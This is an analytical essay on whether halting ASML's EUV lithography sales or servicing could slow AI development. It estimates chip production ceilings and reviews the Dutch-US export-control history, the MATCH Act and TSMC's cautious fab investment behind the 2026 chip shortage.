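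ASML cannot raise production quickly. Patel divides the machine into four main parts, each with its own chain of specialist suppliers. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and the optics and wafer stage come from Europe. Patel thinks each machine contains about 18 mirrors, so 60 machines a year need about 1,080. That is too few for mass production but a lot for the small number of people who know how to make them. ASML then assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

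### What the existing machines could make

Patel's estimate starts with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's latest generation. It takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres, and 170,000 wafers of memory. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Most of the remaining passes must be for memory, at four or five per wafer, so a halt would limit memory as well as processors.

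Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time. In a year it can then make

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines for each gigawatt of chips per year, and Patel uses 3.5. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines already installed and expects 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. He gives no figures for 2028 and 2029, so the table uses 90 and 95. Each year's ceiling is what the machines in place at the end of that year could make in 12 months if they made only AI chips and their memory.

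| End of year | Delivered that year | Installed, no halt | Ceiling, no halt (GW a year) | Ceiling, halt at start of 2026 | Ceiling, halt at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 250–300 | 71–86 | 71–86 | 71–86 |
| 2026 | 70 | 320–370 | 91–106 | 71–86 | 91–106 |
| 2027 | 80 | 400–450 | 114–129 | 71–86 | 91–106 |
| 2028 | 90 | 490–540 | 140–154 | 71–86 | 91–106 |
| 2029 | 95 | 585–635 | 167–181 | 71–86 | 91–106 |
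| 2030 | 100 | 685–735 | 196–210 | 71–86 | 91–106 |

On these figures, a halt at the start of 2026 would have limited production to 70–85 gigawatts a year, compared with about 200 in 2030 without a halt. Each year of delay adds 20–30 gigawatts to that limit.

Even the lower ceiling is far above what AI developers use now. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new AI capacity in the United States in 2026, which would need only 70 machines at 3.5 machines per gigawatt. If additions doubled every year, they would reach 80 gigawatts in 2028, so the halt would begin to limit them about two years after it started. OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of computing power in March 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. The existing machines could supply that, but it would leave only 19 to 34 gigawatts a year for everyone else.

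Chips also accumulate from year to year. If we take the middle of Patel's range and assume that new machines arrive evenly through each year, fabs could make about 680 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2030 without a halt and about 390 gigawatts with one. The halt would cut production in 2030 by about 60 per cent, but the five-year total by only about 40 per cent.

ASML's reports broadly support the delivery figures. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026, planned 30 per cent more for 2027, and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. An analyst quoted by LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, put this at about 85 machines and then 110. Patel had expected little more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year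 capacity sprint* that ASML now hopes to pass 100 in 2028 without building new cleanrooms.

By October, even that plan looked too small to meet demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, expects a shortfall in both years. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. If ASML holds deliveries at 110 a year after 2028, fabs will have 730 to 780 machines by the end of 2030, enough for about 210 to 225 gigawatts. A halt would therefore take away slightly more than Patel's figures suggest.

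### What could move the ceiling

The most doubtful assumption is that every machine could serve AI. EUV machines also make processors for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. If those products kept half the machines, a halt at the start of 2026 would have left 36 to 43 gigawatts a year for AI, and with additions doubling yearly, the shortage would have begun in 2027. Patel thinks phone and PC makers have little capacity left to give up, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. This is hard to reconcile with Patel's other figures, in which new American data centres use only about a quarter of the machines. AI companies can probably take more capacity than Patel thinks, but only by outbidding other buyers.

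Fabs would also have to rearrange their production lines. Patel's interviewer guessed that the industry makes about 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. That is 1.8 million a year, enough for about 33 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. To reach 70 gigawatts or more, chipmakers would have to use their 5-nanometre and 2-nanometre lines for AI chips too, and memory makers would have to switch machines to AI memory at the same pace. Lithography machines in memory factories cannot relieve a shortage of processors.

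The estimate of 200 gigawatts without a halt also depends on fab space, because chipmakers would need somewhere to put 400 more machines and the equipment that goes around them. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build. Heise's *Lithography systems* adds that chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after a machine is delivered. If fabs are late, some of the machines withheld by a halt would have stood idle anyway.

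A bigger uncertainty is how fast the machines work. ASML rates its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, and its executives now cite 230. The previous model processed 160. Both models are much faster than Patel's figure of 75.

| Wafers an hour | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling for 250–300 machines (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 3.4 | 74–89 |
| 160 (rating of the previous model) | 1.6 | 158–189 |
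| 220 (rating of the current model) | 1.2 | 217–260 |

Part of the gap is probably real, because ASML rates its machines at a set dose of light and chipmakers often expose each wafer for longer to reduce defects. Some of the installed machines are also old and slow. But if the true average were 110 instead of 75, the ceiling after a halt would be close to 110 to 130 gigawatts, and developers would take even longer to reach it. The comparison between a halt and no halt is more reliable than either number. If old and new machines are equally fast, a halt at the start of 2026 would leave fabs with 36 to 41 per cent of the EUV capacity they would otherwise have in 2030, whatever the speed.

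Customers can also buy upgrades from ASML that make their existing machines faster, and these have become a large business. *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's October results interview, puts revenue from servicing and upgrades at €3.3 billion for one quarter, €400 million more than ASML had forecast, mostly because of upgrades. Chipmakers like upgrades because they add capacity quickly and take up no extra floor space. Making 250 to 300 machines 10 per cent faster adds as much capacity as delivering 25 to 30 new ones, so customers could still expand substantially if a halt exempted upgrades. Extending the halt to upgrades would also deny customers the improvements that ASML plans for new models, which should reach 260 wafers an hour in 2027.

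If the halt covered only EUV, chipmakers could also go back to older methods, buying immersion DUV machines and making 7-nanometre chips by multipatterning. ASML expects to have capacity for about 130 of these machines in 2026 and plans 30 per cent more for 2027. Patel's interviewer argued that the loss of performance might not be so large. The A100, a 7-nanometre Nvidia chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the much newer B100 performs only about three times as many. Some of that gain came from better design, which Nvidia could apply to a new 7-nanometre chip.

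Patel replied that such comparisons understate the gap, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Chips made on an older node each have less computing power, so more data has to travel over the slower connections between chips and racks. Patel gave the example of two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, which run roughly 20 times faster on Nvidia's Blackwell chips than on the earlier Hopper chips when each user receives text at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second.

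The example supports the interviewer's argument at least as much as Patel's. Hopper and Blackwell come from the same manufacturing node, as Patel says, so the 20-fold gain came from design and networking, without better lithography. Patel maintains that some of these improvements would not work at 7 nanometres. But a long halt would make compute more valuable, and he accepts that chipmakers might return to the old node if its value rose enough.

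A limit in gigawatts also does not cap computing power. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips every two years. New chips also use more power, so performance per gigawatt rises more slowly. Fabs limited to 80 gigawatts of chips a year could therefore still add more computing power each year than the year before. In the simple model of how losing an input slows AI development, q would keep growing after M stopped growing.

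Two of these effects, the needs of other chip buyers and the difficulty of converting production lines, would make a halt take effect sooner. Faster machines, upgrades, older nodes and better designs would delay its impact. Even a halt lasting years would slow the growth of frontier developers' compute later and less sharply than one would expect from the figures for machines alone.

How quickly deliveries resumed after a halt would depend on whether ASML kept building machines during it. If ASML built and stored them, customers could claim them as soon as the halt ended, and the main delay would be installation. Somebody would have to pay for the stored machines, and a year's production at 2027 rates would be worth around $30 billion. If ASML stopped production, its suppliers might lose specialised workers, and deliveries could take years to recover.

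### Withdrawing service and parts

Under a stronger halt, ASML would also stop repairing, upgrading and supplying parts for the machines it had already sold, so chip production would fall instead of levelling off.

EUV machines depend on ASML's help. The company stations engineers alongside them in customers' fabs. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, a job that nobody has been able to automate and that engineers learn only by doing. The light source shoots at 50,000 droplets a second, so it is likely to wear. Worn parts also go back to ASML, which reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned from fabs and its own factories. A fab without access to ASML would have to repair worn parts itself or do without them.

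Service revenue is a poor measure of this dependence because it combines work that keeps machines running with work that makes them faster. ASML took in €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, and attributes the growth to a larger installed base, heavier use of the machines by some customers, and more EUV upgrades. Losing access to upgrades would deprive a customer of future growth, but being unable to replace a failed part might put the whole machine out of use.

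With support, lithography machines can last for decades. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s. But to keep the PAS 5500s running, ASML had to start redesigning their electronics about ten years ago, because suppliers had stopped making the old components and engineers who understood the machines were retiring. If ASML needs a special programme to maintain a relatively simple machine, owners of EUV machines would struggle to maintain theirs without its help.

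Chipmakers would have some time, however. Their own skilled engineers have worked beside ASML's for years and could strip parts from some machines to repair others. Fabs could also shift working machines to the most valuable chips. How much time these measures would add depends on facts that chipmakers and ASML have little reason to publish, such as how many spare parts fabs keep and which repairs only ASML can do. There seems to be no public measurement of how quickly EUV output falls without servicing.

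The table uses illustrative rates to show how much depends on the answer. It starts from 79 gigawatts a year, the middle of the range for a halt at the start of 2026, and again assumes that AI could use every machine. The last column gives the time until output falls below the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add in 2026.

| Output lost each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until below 20 GW |
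|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 | 64 | 57 | 13 years |
| 30% | 55 | 39 | 27 | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 39 | 20 | 10 | 2 years |
| 80% | 16 | 3 | 1 | 10 months |

If the loss without service were 10 per cent a year, withdrawing service would add little to the effect of the sales halt, but at 80 per cent it would cut chip production quickly enough to use in an emergency. The decline might also be uneven. A misaligned machine may still run at full speed while printing layers that do not line up, so a fab could lose most of its working chips before it lost many machines.

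ASML may also have a much faster method. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. It is not publicly known what such a command does, how long its effects would last, or whether owners could defeat it by disconnecting the machines and finding engineers to restart them. A command meant to keep an invader from using Taiwan's fabs might also work badly against the fabs' normal owners, who know the equipment and would have more time to prepare once they heard the threat.

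If it did work everywhere, it would stop production of new AI chips within hours, except for chips made without EUV and wafers that had already passed their last EUV step. It would also stop production of advanced processors for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. A gradual withdrawal of service would probably leave makers of cheaper electronics short of chips first, because AI developers could outbid them.

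## The Netherlands and control over ASML

The Dutch government is the obvious candidate to order a halt to EUV sales. It has already used export licences to keep ASML's machines from Chinese customers, in 2019 and again in January 2024, both times under pressure from the United States. The negotiations behind those decisions are the best evidence on whether a small country that hosts a chokepoint can use it for its own purposes.

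### The negotiations over sales to China

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to immersion DUV machines, which they could still buy.

In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* describes the rules as effectively an embargo. The rules also barred Americans from supporting chip production at certain Chinese fabs, and within days American equipment companies stopped installing machines there and withdrew their staff. But ASML could still sell immersion machines to China. President Biden raised this with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that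 month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit the sales.

Dylan, who interviewed former officials of both governments, gives the fullest account of what followed. The two countries based their rules on overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine lines up a new layer of a chip with the one below. The Dutch restricted ASML's best immersion models, and four months later the United States claimed authority over two less precise ones.

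| Date | Government | What it did | ASML machines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocked the first sale to China | EUV |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for an overlay of 1.5 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Required licences for an overlay of 1.5 to 2.4 nm, if the buyer makes advanced chips | NXT:1970i, 1980i |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Withdrew licences it had already issued | NXT:2050i, 2100i |
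| September 2024 | Netherlands | Required its own licences for an overlay of 1.5 to 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i, 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment | Machines re-exported from third countries |

The Dutch government regained its authority over those machines by adopting the American policy. After it matched the American rule in September 2024, the United States stopped applying its own rule to them.

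Chinese buyers used the year or so between the deal and its full enforcement to buy ASML machines. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued new licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. According to reports cited by Dylan, ASML delivered 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and its share of immersion sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent.

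American officials believed the Dutch had promised something else. One told Dylan that the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was blunter when she met Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, in November 2023. The size of the sales had surprised the Dutch government too, and it withdrew the licences for two of the best models the following January. For several months the Dutch government apparently did not know what ASML was shipping, which it would need to know to use the company as a chokepoint.

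### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The United States can claim authority over a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands because the machine contains American parts. American export controls normally do not apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, an exemption called the de minimis rule. In October 2023 the United States cut the permitted share to zero for certain lithography machines, so a single controlled part was enough to require an American licence.

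The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how a product is made. It even covers goods made in a plant whose major equipment comes from American technology or software. According to Steinfeld, the rule now has eight versions, most written since 2018. In August 2020 the first Trump administration used one to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip design company, from foreign goods containing American technology. The Biden administration added two more versions in December 2024, one for chipmaking equipment.

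The US Commerce Department can write such rules without asking Congress. It can also add a company to its list of restricted buyers without inviting public comment, and courts rarely overrule it on national security. American officials therefore have the legal authority and the institutions that Farrell and Newman thought a government needs to exploit a network.

ASML would find it very hard to escape these rules. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its American subsidiary Cymer builds the light source, and another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that find defects too small for other methods to detect. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. Even if ASML moved all this work to Europe, its machines would still contain chips that American companies designed with American software.

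American officials can therefore enforce a ban either by penalising ASML for breaking it or by stopping the American parts from leaving the country.

### Whether ASML gave the Dutch leverage

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the popular idea that a medium-sized country can gain influence over AI by controlling a chokepoint. ASML should be the most favorable case, so if it gave the Dutch government no influence over the United States, a weaker chokepoint would be unlikely to do better. The essay, which previews a longer paper, draws on interviews with senior former officials from both countries. Dylan sorted their answers into categories.

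The evidence suggests that without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines when they did. Dutch policy towards China had hardened, but it concentrated on reducing dependence on Chinese imports. The restrictions also threatened a large business. China accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers that year, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

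Several events look like signs of Dutch leverage. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American companies first, especially Lam Research. They also addressed a longstanding Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, publicly called the controls "a down payment" to show allies that the United States would share the cost. The Dutch then took five months to issue their own rules and let ASML keep shipping for months afterwards. Even the American claim of authority in October 2023 helped the Dutch, who could tell China that they had no choice.

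Dylan thinks most of this was coordination. The United States would not have imposed the 2022 controls unless it expected them to damage Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed on the timetable for the Dutch rules in advance, and the extra shipments ended soon after American officials found out about them. The United States could also have used the foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table", from the beginning.

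Former American officials said the United States waited mainly because the Biden administration was committed to working with allies. Some also mentioned the risk that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned a fear that the Dutch would retaliate by withholding ASML's machines. Several regretted not having pushed harder and sooner.

This is fairly good evidence that Dutch control of ASML did not restrain the United States in this dispute, since these officials would have had to weigh the danger. But the Dutch do not seem to have made a threat, so the evidence does not show that one would have failed. The interviewees were also recalling a negotiation their side had largely won. Dylan spent only a few weeks on the research and does not give the number of interviews. The study covers a single negotiation, about China, in which the two governments shared some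 concerns and neither was trying to slow AI development as a whole.

The Dutch had some influence, but it came from being an American ally. Respect for the alliance probably led the United States to wait a year or more before using its strongest legal powers. An American government that cared less about allies would have had less reason to wait.

Dylan concludes that a medium-sized country needs to meet three conditions to have real leverage over a leading power:

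1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the country itself.
3. The country can withstand retaliation for long enough, whether in the same supply chain or in other areas such as finance and security.

The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. The second is harder to judge. Losing all future EUV machines would eventually cost the American AI industry far more than ASML's entire revenue, but existing machines would shield American developers from the effects for perhaps two years, while ASML would lose income at once. The third condition is the hardest to meet for a small country that depends on the United States for its defence. Beyond the general requirement that a holder be able to bear the losses from acting, it must survive any retaliation, which may have nothing to do with chips.

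### A Dutch halt without American consent

In the dispute over China, the United States wanted ASML to stop selling and the Dutch government was reluctant. In a worldwide halt, the Dutch government would want to stop sales and the United States would want them to resume. American law would then be much less useful to the United States, because the foreign direct product rule can only forbid sales. Withholding Cymer's light sources would reinforce the halt, because ASML cannot finish an EUV machine without them.

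American officials could still hurt ASML's other business by blocking parts for its older machines, or hurt the Netherlands through tariffs, finance or defence. Dylan says a Dutch cut-off would likely lead to mutually assured destruction at best. One interviewee said stopping deliveries would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch had never shown. A Dutch threat to do so is therefore hard to believe, which makes ASML a poor tool for winning concessions from the United States. A government that wanted to slow AI would not need others to believe its threat, but it would have to carry out the halt and endure the consequences for years.

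Dutch law might be another obstacle. The refusals of 2019 and 2024 both concerned China, so they did not test whether ministers could legally refuse exports to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where the leading chipmakers operate.

The United States could halt EUV production worldwide on its own, since it controls the light source. Germany might be able to do the same through Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, or Trumpf, which makes the laser. So more than one government could stop production to try to slow AI, though keeping it going requires the cooperation of several. But the United States, which has the most power over ASML, is also home to most of the leading AI developers, and it has used that power only against a rival.

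### The MATCH Act

After January 2024, Chinese fabs kept buying the immersion machines that the rules still allowed. IO+ puts their DUV purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion, and reports that more than 300 of the machines are thought to be running in China. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would stop these sales and restrict the servicing of machines already in China.

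The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese facilities that it covers.
2. American diplomats ask allied governments to adopt equivalent restrictions.
3. After 150 days, the two departments certify whether each ally has done so. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is taking concrete steps.
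4. If an ally has not complied, the Commerce Department claims authority over its equipment and applies the restrictions itself.

Under the bill, equipment counts as a chokepoint unless China or another listed country makes enough of it to meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand, and chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use it. All immersion DUV machines qualify automatically. The sales ban would cover all of China, except existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate. The Dutch and American rules of 2023 and 2024 covered only particular models or buyers.

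The Senate text requires a licence for servicing, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. It counts repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and troubleshooting as servicing. The affected facilities include plants that make advanced chips and every facility belonging to Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmakers or any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.

The bill would also let the United States claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine containing a chip presumed to come from American technology, software or equipment. American chip design software is so widely used that a foreign toolmaker could remove every American part from its machines and still need an American licence.

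A 150-day deadline would give Chinese fabs time to stockpile machines and spare parts, as they did in 2023. The drafters expected this and required officials who extend the deadline to report what they are doing to prevent it. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would have set a 240-day deadline, with a possible 60-day extension, and made the law expire after five years.

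### Arguments over the bill

American toolmakers have lost Chinese customers whom Dutch and Japanese companies can still supply, because allied export rules are looser. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, says the bill would close this "allied gap". Supporters also point out that Huawei depends on immersion machines for its AI chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that selling the machines will not protect ASML in the long run, because China will use them to build an industry that drives ASML out of the market.

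Servicing may help China build that industry. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that allied and American servicing speeds up the development of China's own immersion machines, which are not yet ready for production. But Chiu also thinks the United States can already respond under its existing rules. If so, the MATCH Act would mainly force an administration to use powers it already has.

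ASML, by contrast, has repeatedly criticised the bill on the grounds that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Other critics quoted by IO+ think Chinese engineers would take apart and copy the machines they can no longer get serviced. Both sides could be partly right, since continued sales and servicing give Chinese engineers experience with the best machines, while a ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers. ASML also has a financial interest in opposing the bill, because it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports JPMorgan's estimate that the bill would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent.

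The Dutch government objects mainly to the American claim of authority. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). He also argued that the bill covers technology that cannot make AI chips (Xinhua, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*, 2026). This objection is reasonable if the aim is only to limit Chinese AI, because immersion machines also make chips for many ordinary products. It matters less to supporters who want to hold back China's chip industry in general.

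The Dutch are working with Germany, France and the European Commission on a response. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, warning that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect.

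None of these responses threatens to withhold EUV machines from American customers. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Dutch government will ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if it passes. This fits Dylan's finding that the Dutch do not use ASML as a weapon against the United States, even in disputes about ASML itself.

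China can retaliate too. Regulations it issued in April 2026 allow countermeasures against laws that other countries apply outside their own borders. IO+ reports that, under decrees China adopted this year, a foreign company could face heavy penalties for breaking a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML might therefore break Chinese law if it stopped servicing machines to obey American law. China could also restrict exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

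As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the MATCH Act but was close to doing so. Its supporters were attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress expected to hold the final vote before its holiday recess. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had described the bill as an initiative of Congress, without promising to stop it.

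The version heading for a vote keeps the 150-day deadline but softens the rules on servicing. Earlier plans would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while this version would require it to get American permission. How much this slows Chinese chipmaking depends on how many licences the US administration grants. It could refuse nearly all of them so that China's existing machines wear down, or grant them in exchange for Chinese concessions on other issues.

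## TSMC's cautious investment and the chip shortage

Nobody has yet cut off the whole world's supply of chips or chipmaking machines to slow AI. The closest case is an accidental shortage at TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. TSMC held back its spending on new fabs in 2023 and 2024, and by 2026 its customers wanted far more chips than it could make.

### Why a foundry fears overbuilding

A foundry spends most of its money on buildings and machines, and it has to pay for them before it knows how many chips it will sell. For example, a $20 billion fab with its cost spread over five years costs $4 billion a year whether it is full or half empty. If orders fall short, the foundry saves little by making fewer chips, and it may have to accept low prices for years to fill the spare capacity.

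In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of a January call with analysts, TSMC chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because misjudging that year's planned investment of $52–56 billion would be a "big disaster". He said he had spent months asking cloud companies what they gained from AI and checking that they could pay.

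TSMC cannot determine how much capacity to build just by asking its customers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Customers competing for the same market cannot all win the share they plan for.

TSMC also gets only part of the benefit of an extra fab. Patel's interviewer pointed out that TSMC had invested about $100 billion over three years, and that Nvidia was earning about $160 billion a year using only some of that capacity. A shortage also keeps TSMC's fabs full. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that recent price rises had only covered rising costs, and he listed full fabs first among the other reasons for higher profits. TSMC therefore has reason to accept somewhat slower growth rather than risk years of losses by building too much.

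Another company in TSMC's position might have been cautious too. Epoch AI argues that investors who are unsure of their returns will expand in steps and wait for results, and that each step takes longer as projects grow. It estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. That would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

### What TSMC spent

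The table uses TSMC's own figures. Its last column assumes that a new fab takes two to three years to build, as Wei says.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending | When new fabs would start adding output |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | $66 billion together | 2023–2025 |
| 2023 | about $30 billion | 2025–2026 |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 2026–2027 |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 2027–2028 |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | 2028–2029 |

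Patel put the expected 2026 spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $600 billion, roughly ten times TSMC's budget. These companies buy TSMC's chips directly or through designers such as Nvidia, but much of their spending goes on buildings and power, some of it for later years, so the comparison exaggerates the mismatch. A large part of Google's $180 billion, for example, pays for deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and for data centres that will open in 2027.

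Once a fab is built, TSMC needs another one to two years to bring it to full production, Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He expected the 2026 investment to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. In the meantime, TSMC could get more chips only from fabs it already had or was building, for example by converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work.

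### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2026 that TSMC's cautious investment had made it a "de facto brake" on AI data centre construction. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC raised its investment sharply in 2021, during the pandemic's chip shortages, then kept it roughly flat and cut it slightly in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the big cloud companies soon began spending far more. Fabs take years to build, so the shortage appeared later.

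Thompson considers TSMC's behaviour entirely rational, but he says the risk it avoided passed to the cloud companies, which could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by the end of the decade if they cannot get enough chips. He thinks that asking TSMC to build more will not help, because that amounts to asking it to take the risk back, and that only the fear of losing orders to a competitor would make it invest more.

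To show that demand exceeded supply, Thompson quotes executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. None of them names chips as the reason for the shortfall, and Google's finance chief mentions the pace of data centre construction. The link to TSMC comes from Wei, who asked a cloud company about electricity and was told that it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". A company that wants more chips has a motive to tell its supplier this. But by October TSMC had sent its own staff to check power and construction at American data centres, and it still judged that demand exceeded supply.

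The dates support only part of Thompson's claim. An analyst on the January call said TSMC had been unable to meet AI customers' demand since 2024. A fab started the day after ChatGPT's release would not have opened until late 2024 at the earliest, and would have taken longer to reach full production. Low investment in 2023 and 2024 therefore cannot explain the first part of the shortage. Patel attributes the early limits first to advanced packaging, then to power and data centres, and thinks chips themselves became the main constraint again only in 2026. TSMC also dominates packaging, but it can expand that much faster than chip production.

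Other companies also doubted the boom. Patel says that as late as the third quarter of 2025, Google and Amazon expected much less AI demand than Nvidia did. If so, TSMC would have had to build fabs in 2023 for orders that some of its largest customers did not yet expect to place.

### Who went without chips

Google is the clearest case of a company ordering chips too late. According to Patel, who pieced the story together from supply-chain data, Google agreed to sell Anthropic about a million of its TPU chips before its executives realised how many Google would need. When Google asked TSMC for more in late 2025, TSMC was sold out. It could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026 and would try to supply more in 2027. Google had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia chips, although its own suited it better.

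Nvidia had secured its supply by placing large orders early and agreeing not to cancel them. It will have more than 70 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, according to figures that Patel's interviewer attributes to him. TSMC says it does not "play favorites" among customers, but Patel thinks it prefers some products to others. For example, he thinks TSMC would rather make ordinary processors for Amazon than AI chips, because it expects demand for ordinary processors to be steadier.

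The shortage also raised the rental price of old chips. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. It rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. Some AI companies have since signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40, even though newer chips do far more work for the money and might have been expected to push the price down to about $1 by 2026.

This is good evidence that chips were scarce, but not that supply was growing slowly. Patel points out that an H100 can now run much better models than it could three years ago, and produce more text with them, so customers will pay more for it. Rents could have risen for that reason even if TSMC had expanded quickly. The $2.40 figure is also the highest price he had seen, not an average.

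When short rental contracts ended, frontier developers could outbid the previous users. Sastry and colleagues expected a quota on chip production to have a similar effect. OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing. Patel estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the start of 2025 to 2 gigawatts at the end, and in March 2026 he expected both companies to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Anthropic would have had an easier time if it had ordered more, but it deliberately bought less than it could because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue fell short. It then had to turn to providers it would once have avoided.

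### How much the shortage slowed AI

Frontier AI did not visibly slow down. The world's AI computing capacity kept doubling about every nine months, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. TSMC's sales of high-performance chips, a category that includes AI chips, rose from an average of about $18 billion a quarter in 2025 to $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that growth came from higher prices, but each new generation of chips also gets more computing power out of a wafer.

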